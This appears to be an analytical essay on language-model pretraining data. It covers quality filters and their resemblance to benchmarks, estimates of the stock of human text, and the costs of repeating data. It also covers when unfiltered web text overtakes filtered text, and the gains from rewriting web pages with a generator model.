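A filter that favours pages resembling exam questions will make a model better at exam questions, whether or not the model becomes more able in general. *Gaperon* (2025) tested whether quality filters favour such pages by hiding 35 documents made from benchmark questions in a large web corpus and comparing how highly four quality classifiers ranked them. The classifiers that gave models more ability per token generally ranked the hidden documents higher. The paper singled out DCLM's classifier as likely to increase the share of leaked test questions in the training data.

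FLUX deliberately takes this resemblance further. Its pipeline has two classifiers and keeps a page if either one accepts it. One is DCLM's, with a stricter threshold. For the other, Gowtham and colleagues compared about a million web pages with practice questions from nine benchmarks and used the closest 10% as examples of good text. They tested their models on the same nine benchmarks. They searched the training text for overlaps with the test questions and removed the 243 documents they found, which rules out most direct copying, but the remaining pages could still be unusually close to the tests in topic and style.

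So some of the 1.5x is probably specific to these benchmarks and would not carry over to other tasks, though how much is uncertain. Better cleaning accounts for part of the lead, since FLUX text was ahead of DCLM text by about a point in tests with 530-million-parameter models before either classifier ran. But without its classifiers, FLUX beat FineWeb by only half a point in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model.

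Targeted selection is legitimate, since companies want models that are good at particular things. But forecasters need to know whether a multiplier measured on nine mostly easy tests also applies to, say, running a long software project. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* gives a reason for caution. If text that a classifier rates as better taught generally useful skills, one might expect training on it to make models learn lower-rated text faster, but it did not.

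### Good text in the rejected tiers

There is also evidence that current filters are far from perfect. Most pipelines give each page a single quality score and keep the pages above a threshold. A page could be dull in style but full of careful reasoning, and a single score can't measure both separately.

Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, tested what is lost this way, using a private web corpus at Amazon. Three classifiers had sorted the corpus into 200 quality levels. Production training mixes draw mainly on level 200, and the researchers looked for useful pages in levels 191 to 199 and levels 150 to 190. They had a language model label 14 million pages for 14 properties, such as educational level, depth of reasoning and how quickly the information goes out of date. Then they trained smaller models to apply the labels with less computation.

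The researchers first trained models on pages selected by one property at a time, using 42.8 billion tokens for each run. They then combined the five best properties into 12 compound filters and tested those in the same way. The most useful property was timeliness, or how long a page's content stays true. Models learned more from tutorials and explanations of scientific laws, which stay true for years, than from news and stock prices.

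The measure was the loss on the answers to benchmark questions. With the best compound filter, text from levels 191 to 199 beat the unfiltered top level by 6.7% on reasoning and 13.7% on coding. Filtered text from the lower tier, which pipelines often discard, beat the top level on coding but not on reasoning. This also matters for the quantity of usable text, because the lower tier holds about five times as many tokens as levels 191 to 199.

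However, the comparison slightly favors the rejected text. The top level also improved when the researchers removed its short-lived pages, so comparing filtered text with filtered text would be fairer. Strict filters helped most with numerical reasoning and code, but looser ones preserved more factual knowledge. On MMLU, the one knowledge test, the best filter improved the levels just below the top by only 2.0%. The runs were also small, at 14 to 57 billion tokens each.

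CuraWeb gives a different reason to doubt single scores. Li and colleagues rated samples of several datasets on the value of their content. FineWeb-Edu rated highest at 0.610, compared with 0.521 for CuraWeb and 0.448 for DCLM. Yet models trained on FineWeb-Edu had the lowest average score in their test. Nearly half of FineWeb-Edu's pages fall into its three largest subject categories, compared with about a quarter for CuraWeb. A model may learn less from a hundred excellent pages on one subject than from a mixture of good pages on many subjects, so the best subset of the web is not simply the pages with the best individual scores. This makes the best subset harder to find, and suggests that filtering has not yet reached its limit.

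### How much human text is there?

The size of the pool also matters, because a larger pool contains more good text. The best-known estimate, published in 2024 by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They adjusted the figure for quality and for training on the same text several times, so it is not a count of distinct pages. They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

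The estimate of 300 trillion tokens is loose because it depends on how good a page must be to count as usable. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% to 40% of the indexed web is good enough to train on. DCLM's classifier kept only 10% of the pages that remained after rule-based filtering and deduplication. A developer who insists on DCLM's standard has far fewer than 300 trillion tokens.

New pages add to the pool slowly. Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot roughly once a month, and Gowtham and colleagues got about 50 billion tokens from the December 2025 snapshot after filtering. Twelve snapshots like it would add 0.6 trillion tokens a year, or 16% of the size of DCLM. This estimate is probably too high, because many pages in a new snapshot also appear in older ones, and FLUX removed copies across only two snapshots.

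Other languages are a larger source of text. If English is about a fifth of the web's tokens, a developer who keeps only English discards the other four fifths. Those pages could teach a model a lot about the world, although many of their facts are presumably also available in English.

### Putting a number on the ceiling

Nobody seems to have directly estimated the most that filtering web text could give. Patel and Han don't say how much better the best web text could be. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text, which limits how far a developer can scale up, but not how much compute better selection could save. People who build datasets usually measure only the improvement over the previous dataset.

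The share of DCLM's tokens that are useless puts a rough limit on how much more filtering can give. Another 10x gain would require nine in ten of them to be dispensable. FLUX suggests that at least a third of the compute spent on DCLM text was avoidable, as measured on its nine benchmarks. The true share could be far higher, because even well-written pages mostly repeat what a model has already learned. In the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, the gains would come from removing this redundancy.

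Another approach is to extrapolate from the shrinking of past steps. Suppose each two-year step has *r* times the logarithmic gain of the step before it. If the latest step gave a multiplier of *m*, then all later steps together give

$$m^{\,r/(1-r)}$$

If the 1.5x from FLUX is the latest step and each step is half as large as the one before (*r* = 0.5), all future filtering would add another 1.5x. With *r* = 0.8, it would add about 5x. If the steps don't shrink, the formula has no limit, but the gain from filtering a fixed pool is still limited. The fall from the reported 10x in 2024 to 1.5x would imply an *r* of about 0.18 and a remaining gain of only 1.1x. But those two figures come from different tests, and a single ratio is a very weak basis for a trend.

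A remaining gain of 1.1x to 5x therefore seems like a reasonable guess for English web text. This assumes that public datasets are a fair guide and that benchmarks measure what matters. The estimate could rise well above 5x if most of the tokens in today's best datasets were found to be redundant.

Developers could estimate how much more filtering can give by trying hundreds of filters on one pool of text at one training budget, then checking how quickly the best result stops improving. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* includes a measure of dataset quality that would make this practical, because small, cheap training runs can estimate it. Varshney and colleagues did something like the first step with their 12 compound filters, but they wanted to find the best filter, so they did not estimate how much a better one could still add.

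## Do the gains from filtering shrink as training runs grow?

The estimate that better filters could still give gains of 1.1x to 5x comes from small training runs. FLUX, for example, trained on only 60 billion tokens, while DCLM alone contains 3.8 trillion, so the best pages lasted for the whole run. The largest runs use up the best pages and must repeat them or add worse ones, which reduces the gain from filtering.

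### How much text a large run needs

A run with *N* parameters and *D* tokens uses about 6*ND* FLOP. If the developer trains on *r* tokens per parameter, then *D* = *rN*, and the number of tokens for a run of *C* FLOP is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}$$

The Chinchilla experiments found that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of training compute. Developers use far more, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, both for customers and during reinforcement learning. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that current practice reaches about 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the compute-optimal amount. DeepSeek V4 used about 600.

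The table applies the formula to runs of different sizes and shows how many times each would have to go through DCLM if DCLM were its only training data.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Passes through DCLM | Tokens at 600 per parameter | Passes through DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.06 trillion | 0.02 | 0.3 trillion | 0.08 |
| 10²⁵ | 6 trillion | 1.5 | 32 trillion | 8 |
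| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 5 | 100 trillion | 26 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 11 | 220 trillion | 59 |

Real runs repeat their web text less than this because they also train on code, books, other languages and synthetic text. Still, a strict filter that leaves enough text for a 10²¹ FLOP run leaves far too little for a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

### What repetition costs

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure what a repeated token is worth. A few passes cost almost nothing. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. They summarised their results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have taught the model as much:

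$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left(1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right)$$

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is estimated at about 15. Four passes over a dataset are then worth 3.7 times its size in fresh text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times. More passes can never bring this above 16 times, so DCLM could never be worth more than about 61 trillion fresh tokens.

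Even this is too optimistic, because the formula only allows for repetition that stops helping. With enough passes the model starts to memorise the text, and its loss on new text rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this. In its simplest form the penalty is a constant times *R* × *N*/*U*, so it grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token. Since *R* = *D*/*U* − 1 and *C* = 6*ND*, the penalty can be rewritten:

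$$R\,\frac{N}{U} = \frac{C}{6U^2} - \frac{N}{U}$$

When the number of passes is large, the first term dominates, so the damage depends on compute and unique text and hardly at all on whether the developer chose a large model or a long run. A filter that keeps a tenth as much text makes the damage about 100 times worse. If compute grows tenfold, a developer needs about 3.2 times as much unique text to keep the damage constant, which in practice means a looser filter. This is only a rough rule, because Lovelace and colleagues got a better fit by adding exponents to the penalty.

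Better training methods can reduce the problem. Weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero, makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times its usual value cut the penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues asked how much a developer with unlimited compute could learn from just 200 million tokens. They raised weight decay up to 30-fold or more, repeated the text, trained several models and averaged their predictions. Their best group of models did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text, and their fitted curves imply a limit of 5.17 times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that hiding some of the input tokens during training helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

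These gains postpone the shortage by a few years at most. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows 1.03x a year and pretraining compute grows 4x a year. By the square-root formula, 4x more compute requires twice as many tokens.

The newest model designs also make the shortage worse. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them with dense models that use the same number of parameters per token. Small dense models could train on text repeated eight times with little harm, but mixtures of experts began to suffer at four repetitions and did worse than the dense models at 32. The harm rose with the total number of parameters, including idle ones. With strong enough dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, mixtures of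 experts did better than dense models even at 64 repetitions, though no method fully made up for the lack of fresh text.

### Filters that loosen as compute grows

The best filter should therefore depend on the size of the run. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed this for models that learn to match images with captions. They used a popular filter that kept the best 10% of 128 million image–caption pairs. When the model trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5 points. From about 450 million, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, training on the unfiltered pool was better.

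They also compared stricter and looser cut-offs, using a different score to rank the pairs. Their fitted curves put the best cut-off at the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% for runs of 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs. Training on the top 10% helped the model most at first, but after four passes, another pass through it helped less than a first pass through much lower-ranked pairs.

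*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in text. The researchers mixed high-scoring pages from DCLM with ordinary ones and varied how strictly they selected the high-scoring pages. Using the top 5% worked best up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which using the top 10% worked better.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* found that ten passes over DCLM can beat one pass over a set ten times as large. This seems to suggest that the gains from filtering need not shrink as training runs grow, but the result depends on the training method. With the usual weight decay, a 12.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.489 on 22 tasks after ten passes, compared with 0.550 when trained on fresh DCLM text. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 0.523, enough to beat the larger set. The paper also predicts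 that the result will fail once text is much scarcer than compute, when a couple of passes over the larger set would work better.

That paper also found that repeating filtered text does less harm when the model is small relative to the number of training tokens. This complicates the argument that filtering matters less because developers train far past the compute-optimal amount. Their runs need more text, but because their models are relatively small, they also lose less from repeating it.

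### Training on the unfiltered web

Image–caption models trained on unfiltered data eventually beat those trained on data selected by a popular filter. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested whether the same happens with language models. They couldn't afford to train on all of Common Crawl, so they took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's 240-trillion-token starting pool. They trained dense models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters until the models stopped improving or they could no longer pay for more training. They also tuned weight decay to reduce the harm from repeating data.

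On the smallest sample they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions of it:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages that don't repeat themselves much | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass the three filters above and similar rules | 13% |
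| DCLM | The best RefinedWeb pages, after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They measured each model's average loss on three collections of cleaner text: a filtered web corpus, a set of educational pages and a set of model-written textbooks. With little compute, models trained on unfiltered text did worst. With at least 330 million parameters and enough passes through the sample, they did better than models trained on the output of any of the five filters. The 15-million-parameter model showed no such reversal, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes.

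DCLM's filter may have done worse because it left only about 14 million tokens of this sample, very few for a model with a billion parameters. To check this, Mohri and colleagues gave the DCLM version 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered text and the looser filters still did better.

They then added deliberately bad text. In one test, they added web pages with each page's words shuffled into random order. This hurt the 15-million-parameter model, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, even when they outnumbered the normal text several times over. The only exception was the largest amount, eight times the original sample, where the model was still behind when training stopped. A shuffled page about France still contains "France" and "Paris" together, so it can teach a model that the two are related.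 Pages of made-up words, which contain no such information, did little harm to large models.

The paper explains this with a simplified model, a linear network that must learn several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. If the network has enough capacity for every task, learning the useless ones doesn't hurt its performance on the useful ones. If it has too little, the tasks compete for capacity and the network performs worse on some. A small language model may similarly use capacity on junk data that it needs for useful tasks.

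Wrong text should do more harm than useless text. In another simple model from the paper, suppose that a fraction *p* of the relevant training text supports the right answer to a question. A perfect filter, which removes every contradiction and nothing else, reduces the loss on that answer by −ln *p*. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to exam questions and asked a language model to judge them. For astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 pages supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. That makes *p* about 0.94, so even a perfect filter would reduce the loss by only about 0.07. The check covered just four subjects, but it suggests that Common Crawl contains few outright errors for a filter to remove.

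### From small samples to the whole pool

A sample of 670 million tokens is far smaller than 240 trillion, so Mohri and colleagues measured how the crossing point moves as the pool grows. Because of the cost, they did this only for RefinedWeb. For each model and sample, they measured how long the model had to train on unfiltered text to beat its best result on RefinedWeb text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three through a 2-billion-token sample and ten through the 10-billion-token sample. Larger models needed fewer passes. An 80-million-parameter model crossed over on the smallest sample but never on the largest.

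The crossing point thus depends on both the model and the pool, so forecasting it requires a rule for how the two grow together. Mohri and colleagues tried two rules. One fixed the ratio at 600 tokens per parameter, as in DeepSeek V4, and the other fixed the number of passes through the pool at four, which Muennighoff and colleagues found nearly harmless. Each rule gave a pool size and an amount of compute for every model they had trained, and these points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic graph. When they extended the lines to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the crossing came near 10³⁰ FLOP under both rules.

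Mohri and colleagues compared this with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest current runs and a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The first figure seems to have held up, since Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run. Epoch also estimates that frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020. At that pace, training runs would reach 10³⁰ FLOP a little under five years after Grok 4, which was released in 2025.

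Reaching 10³⁰ FLOP could easily take longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027. Growth would then fall from 5x a year to about 2.9x, and the crossing would move to about 2032. Many leading models also use much less compute than Grok 4 did. On 5 December 2026, a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* reported a new statement from Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. A reply pointed out that the largest ones may have used more. A developer that used 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and increased its training compute 2.9x a year would reach 10³⁰ around 2035.

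However, the gain from RefinedWeb's filter would shrink long before it reached zero at 10³⁰ FLOP. Stricter filters leave less text, so they should lose their advantage earlier. By the rough rule for repetition damage, training on the whole pool can use about 4,000 times as much compute as training on DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens before repetition does equal harm.

### What happens to past gains

If the extrapolation is right, the multiplier from filtering falls towards 1 as runs grow. For example, if the best filter gives a 10x gain at 10²⁵ FLOP and no gain at 10³⁰, training compute grows 100,000-fold between those points but effective compute grows only 10,000-fold. In a year when training compute grows 5x, the multiplier would fall to about 0.72 times its earlier value. Models would keep improving, but their lead over models trained on unfiltered text with the same compute would shrink.

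This reversal depends on comparing filtered text with the raw web. The 12x gain in the retraining experiment came from a comparison with OpenWebText, a small set of already selected pages. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to go through OpenWebText thousands of times, so the advantage of the newer, much larger corpora over it should grow with scale. Part of that growing advantage comes from having more text, which a developer using raw Common Crawl in 2019 would already have had. A forecaster who treats the 12x as a fixed gain from filtering will therefore overestimate or underestimate the gain for larger runs, depending on the reference corpus.

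### Weak points in the extrapolation

The full pool is 24,000 times as large as the biggest sample that Mohri and colleagues trained on. The straight lines fit the points very well, but some of the points are extrapolated from runs that stopped before the crossing. The two rules also imply extreme run sizes. At 10³⁰ FLOP and 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and go through the pool about 40 times. With four passes at the same compute, it would have about 170 trillion parameters. The largest model in the experiments had 7 billion. Mohri and colleagues also saw loss rise again after very many passes, even with tuned weight decay, so in some conditions the crossing may never happen.

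Duplicate pages don't scale in proportion either, because a small random sample of the web contains few copies of the same page, while the full crawl contains many. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* found that near copies made up 33% of one version of DCLM and 83% of a version drawn from 20 times as many crawl files. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their conclusions. But if most of the 240 trillion tokens are copies, the pool of distinct text is much smaller, and the crossing could come well before 10³⁰ FLOP. Mixtures of experts, which their study left out, might also make the crossing come earlier. Jha and colleagues found that one pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over DCLM text, though they suspected that a filter of medium strictness would beat both.

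Other limitations may make the study understate the benefit of filtering. Its main measure was loss on text, which may miss part of that benefit. Mohri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that quality classifiers can improve benchmark scores without reducing loss on high-quality text. Their own benchmark results followed roughly the same trends as the loss, but with much more noise. They also studied only pretraining, so they couldn't test whether a model pretrained on a lot of junk responds to post-training as well as one pretrained on filtered data.

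A developer can also include good pages more often than poor ones, instead of simply keeping or discarding each page. Sedova and colleagues found that a model could reuse a small amount of valuable text 15 to 20 times if fresh ordinary text made up the rest of its training. Mohri and colleagues weighted all their text equally. A good measure of quality could therefore still help a developer decide how often to use each page even once it is best not to filter at all, which would keep the multiplier from quality selection somewhat above 1.

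Most developers also train at too small a scale to reach the crossing point. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that, for models trained on 172 billion tokens, filtered web text clearly beat a random sample on eight common benchmarks. Mohri and colleagues agree that filtering should still matter whenever compute is the bottleneck. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run is 10,000 times smaller than the projected crossing with RefinedWeb, so some filtering almost certainly still helps.

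The evidence that filtering gains shrink with scale is much stronger than the evidence for the scale at which they end. Image–caption and text models both show the shrinkage, and it follows from larger runs having to repeat the filtered data more times. The figure of 10³⁰ comes from one study, which used small dense models and a single filter.

The study also left out synthetic text, which could move the crossing in either direction. If poor web pages help because they contain information, adding good synthetic text would make filtered datasets last longer and push the crossing to larger runs. If poor pages help mainly by making it harder for a model to memorise the good ones, Mohri and colleagues think synthetic text might do that better, in which case developers would have little reason to use the poor pages.

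## Does rewriting web text with a model start a new round of gains?

Strict filters leave too little text for large training runs, and the pages they reject contain information a large model can use. Rewriting could ease both problems. A developer gives a generator model a web page and an instruction such as "turn this into questions and answers", then trains a new model on the rewritten text, usually mixed with ordinary web pages.

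### One page in three forms

Suppose a travel page reads: "LOVED the island!! ferry is 12 km + takes 40 mins, goes 9am and 2pm, €8, kids half price. CLICK for hotel deals". A generator could write a question-and-answer version: "How much is the ferry for a child? Children pay half the adult fare of €8, so a child's ticket costs €4." It could also write a table:

| Departures | Distance | Crossing time | Adult fare | Child fare |
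|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 am and 2 pm | 12 km | 40 minutes | €8 | €4 |

The rewritten text could also pose a problem and solve it: "A ferry covers 12 km in 40 minutes. What is its average speed? Forty minutes is two thirds of an hour, so the speed is 12 ÷ (2/3) = 18 km/h."

All of this follows from the original page, but a model may need less compute to learn it from the new versions, which are denser because the generator dropped the advertisement and the noise. The data-curation company DatologyAI tested density with plain summaries in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025). A small model that trained on 10 billion tokens of good web text plus 10 billion tokens of summaries of that text averaged 46.7% on 14 benchmarks, while one that trained on the same web text twice averaged 45.5%.

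The rewritten text is also closer to the way people use models, since only about 3% of ordinary web text is conversational, but this similarity seems to matter less. When DatologyAI raised the share of natural conversation in the training text from 3.67% to 50%, the average score rose only from 43.2% to 44.1%.

Several versions also state the same fact in different words, so a model can't lower its loss just by memorising one sentence. The worked problem gives a result, 18 km/h, that the page only implied.

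### From WRAP to trillions of tokens

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced the method, which they called WRAP, in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite pages from C4, an older and noisy web corpus, in four styles: simple enough for a toddler, like Wikipedia, terse and difficult, and question-and-answer. They mixed the rewritten pages half and half with the originals so that the trained model could still cope with typos and bad grammar.

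They estimated that this made pretraining about 3x faster. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 49.4% on eight general tasks after training on the mixture, compared with 47.3% after training on all of C4. Training on half of C4 gave 47.4%, so doubling the web text did not improve the average.

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) scaled the idea up at Nvidia. Their dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. They used a 12-billion-parameter generator to clean up low-quality pages and turn high-quality ones into five forms, including varied question-and-answer pairs and lists of facts. In models with 8 billion parameters, cleaning up the low-quality pages raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 52.5% to 54.0%. The MMLU score fell by about a point, and the researchers suspect the generator introduced some errors.

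*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) focused on pages that filters throw away. Its method, REWIRE, has a 70-billion-parameter model reason about a page's purpose and then write a better version of the page. About 82% of the documents it added came from pages that DCLM's quality filter would have rejected.

AI companies now use rewriting routinely. DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers reported using it heavily or gaining from it. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, by the Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026), reports that Microsoft used about 7 billion synthetic tokens for Phi-1 in 2023 and about 400 billion for Phi-4 in 2024, and that Alibaba used "trillions" for Qwen3. These counts overstate rewriting because they cover all synthetic text, including text that models wrote from scratch for the early Phi models.

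The 12x figure from Patel and Han's retraining experiment leaves out any gain from rewriting, but estimates of software progress based on comparing finished models already include some of it.

### The choice of baseline

The size of the gain depends heavily on the text used for comparison. DatologyAI trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens from each of several sources. A model trained on text from the company's own rewriting method, BeyondWeb, needed only 23.2 billion tokens, 7.7 times fewer, to match the final score of a model trained on RedPajama, a public web corpus. It needed 66.2 billion tokens, 2.7 times fewer, to match a model trained on Nvidia's synthetic text.

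DatologyAI chose RedPajama because its makers had barely filtered it, while BeyondWeb starts from a high-quality selection of DCLM pages. The 7.7x therefore includes much of the gain from filtering. The 12x also includes that gain, so multiplying the two figures would count much of it twice.

The 2.7x figure is a fairer measure of rewriting, because Nvidia also made that text from pages its classifiers rated highly. It still combines the effect of better rewriting with any advantage from DatologyAI's choice of source pages. The company sells its curation methods and describes BeyondWeb only in outline, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

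These multipliers also leave out the compute that the generator used. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per generator parameter, and training on it takes about 6 FLOP per parameter of the new model. If the generator has *P*<sub>g</sub> parameters, the new model has *P*<sub>t</sub>, and the generator wrote a share *s* of the training text, then

$$\frac{\text{generation compute}}{\text{training compute}} = \frac{s}{3}\cdot\frac{P_g}{P_t}$$

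Tramel applied this kind of accounting to BeyondWeb, assuming every training token was generated. The 7.7x figure fell to about 5.8x with an 8-billion-parameter generator and 6.9x with a 3-billion-parameter one.

Rewriting accounts for a very small share of the compute in large training runs. If a generator with 3 billion parameters writes half the text for a model with 300 billion, it adds less than 0.2% to the training compute. Training a generator with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A developer can therefore use rewriting to improve its largest model, which it can't do by distilling that model into a smaller one.

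### Which rewrites help?

The broadest comparison comes from the company Hugging Face. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten text and half ordinary educational web pages. They used the same one-billion-parameter generator for every instruction in the table below and averaged scores over 12 benchmarks. For comparison, they trained a model on DCLM alone.

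| Instruction to the generator | Introduced by | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Write a mathematical problem with a solution | Niklaus and colleagues | 15.31 |
| Make a table and ask a question about it | Niklaus and colleagues | 14.83 |
| Write varied question-and-answer pairs | Su and colleagues | 14.58 |
| Write a list of frequently asked questions | Niklaus and colleagues | 14.45 |
| Write a step-by-step tutorial | Niklaus and colleagues | 14.30 |
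| *No rewriting: DCLM* | – | 13.77 |
| Continue the text | DatologyAI | 13.73 |
| Reason about the page, then improve it | Nguyen and colleagues | 13.72 |
| Condense the text | Su and colleagues | 13.17 |
| Rewrite in the style of Wikipedia | Maini and colleagues | 13.14 |
| List the key facts | Su and colleagues | 13.11 |
| Summarise | DatologyAI | 13.01 |
| Extract the knowledge as a textbook passage | Su and colleagues | 11.81 |

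Seven of the eight older instructions did not beat DCLM. DatologyAI had used "continue" and "summarise" only as simple baselines, so the table doesn't test BeyondWeb itself. The instructions that worked best all reorganise a page into something a reader could study or be tested on. Paraphrasing in better English helped much less.

The comparison with DCLM is strict because the generator rewrote pages from a weaker source. A model trained only on the original pages scored 11.82. The mathematical format gained 3.5 points over that source, but its 1.5-point lead over DCLM would matter more to a developer who already had DCLM.

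Some of that lead probably comes from the rewritten text resembling the tests, as with filtering. The 12 benchmarks include mathematical word problems and questions about tables. With a better generator, the table format raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension test, by 18.7 points. That alone adds about 1.6 points to the 12-test average, almost half of the format's eventual 3.4-point lead over DCLM. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the same format did worse than DCLM. Copied test questions don't seem to explain the gains, since the rewritten text overlapped with the benchmarks slightly less than its source did.

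A second large study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), avoids most of this problem by measuring loss on varied held-out text. It covers over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on as many as 200 billion tokens. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than models trained on web text. But at larger data budgets, models trained on a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster.

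That range needs two corrections. The web text was unfiltered Common Crawl, so filtering alone would have given part of the gain from rewriting it. And the figures for the largest budgets, up to 8 trillion tokens, come from fitted curves that Kang and colleagues had checked only up to 200 billion tokens.

One explanation for why the mixture beat both of its ingredients is that each lacked some tokens in the held-out text, and a mixture covers more of them. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because Common Crawl alone had the widest coverage and still did worse than the mixture. Niklaus and colleagues also found that mixing helped, mainly because models trained only on rewritten pages did worse on common sense.

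It is unclear what share of the training data should be rewritten text. Kang and colleagues found that the best share converged to about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60% to 80%. The results may differ because of the measures used, since training on a narrow range of text hurts loss on varied text more than it hurts scores on question-and-answer benchmarks.

### Rewriting or repeating

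A developer who runs out of good text can also just train on it again, so rewriting has to beat repetition to be worth the trouble. In every direct comparison here, it did:

- Su and colleagues gave a model eight passes over high-quality text, then replaced four of the passes with rewritten versions. The average score rose from 55.8% to 56.7%.
- Nguyen and colleagues compared four passes over filtered text with two passes over a half-and-half mixture of filtered and rewritten text. Averaged over 22 tasks, the best mixture gained 1.0 points for a model with a billion parameters, 1.3 for one with 3 billion, and 2.5 for one with 7 billion. For the largest model, doubling the supply of web pages gained only 0.5.
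- DatologyAI found that repeating 10 billion tokens of web text gave 45.5%, training on 20 billion fresh tokens gave 46.2%, and BeyondWeb gave 50.4%.
- According to Tramel, the developers of Kimi K2 found that ten different rewrites, each used once, worked at least as well as one rewrite used ten times.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gives a possible reason. The paper estimates how much a model would still benefit from training on a given document. After a model had trained on its web text many times, the average benefit of that text was close to zero, at 0.01. For paraphrases of the same documents it was 0.28, or 0.32 if the researchers had first trained the paraphrasing model for the task. The model could still learn from the new wording, even though the content was largely the same.

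However, these experiments probably overstate the benefit of rewriting, because the generator has usually been trained on far more text than the model that learns from it. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator from a family that Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, over 20 times the largest pool of web text in their experiments. They note that the generator can add knowledge that the original page lacked, so some of the apparent gain from using scarce text better could come from facts outside the pool. In a frontier run, the new model itself trains on most of the usable web, so a small generator has little knowledge to add.

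*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) comes closest to controlling for this. Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to train models with 1 to 4 billion parameters to rewrite web pages, rewarding rewrites that scored higher on quality but preserved the original's meaning, structure and length. The rewrites kept about 95% of the key points in the original pages. Models trained on half web text and half rewritten text still beat models trained on repeated web text, so added knowledge can't explain the whole gain. The relative gain was 14.5% for a model with 400 million parameters but 3.7% for one with 2.8 billion. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite, so it is unclear whether rewriting helps large models more or less than small ones.

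Yu and Xiong also measured how far rewriting can extend a pool of text. They added rewritten text to 7.2 billion good tokens until they had two, three and four times as many. Doubling and tripling the pool worked about equally well, but quadrupling it lowered the score, probably because they had to accept worse rewrites. If a developer's token needs double each year, making a pool go two to three times as far would postpone the shortage by 12 to 19 months.

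A developer can probably get more training data from good text by rewriting it in many formats. Su and colleagues produced 1.5 trillion tokens in five formats from about 450 billion tokens of high-quality pages.

### Do better generators give better data?

If better models wrote better training text, the gains from rewriting could recur, because each new model would rewrite the web more usefully for the next one. Su and colleagues hoped for this, writing that "these improved LLMs will in turn improve our data".

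The experiments so far don't support that hope. Niklaus and colleagues and DatologyAI each kept the instructions fixed and varied the size of the generator within one model family. Scores in the two columns are on different scales.

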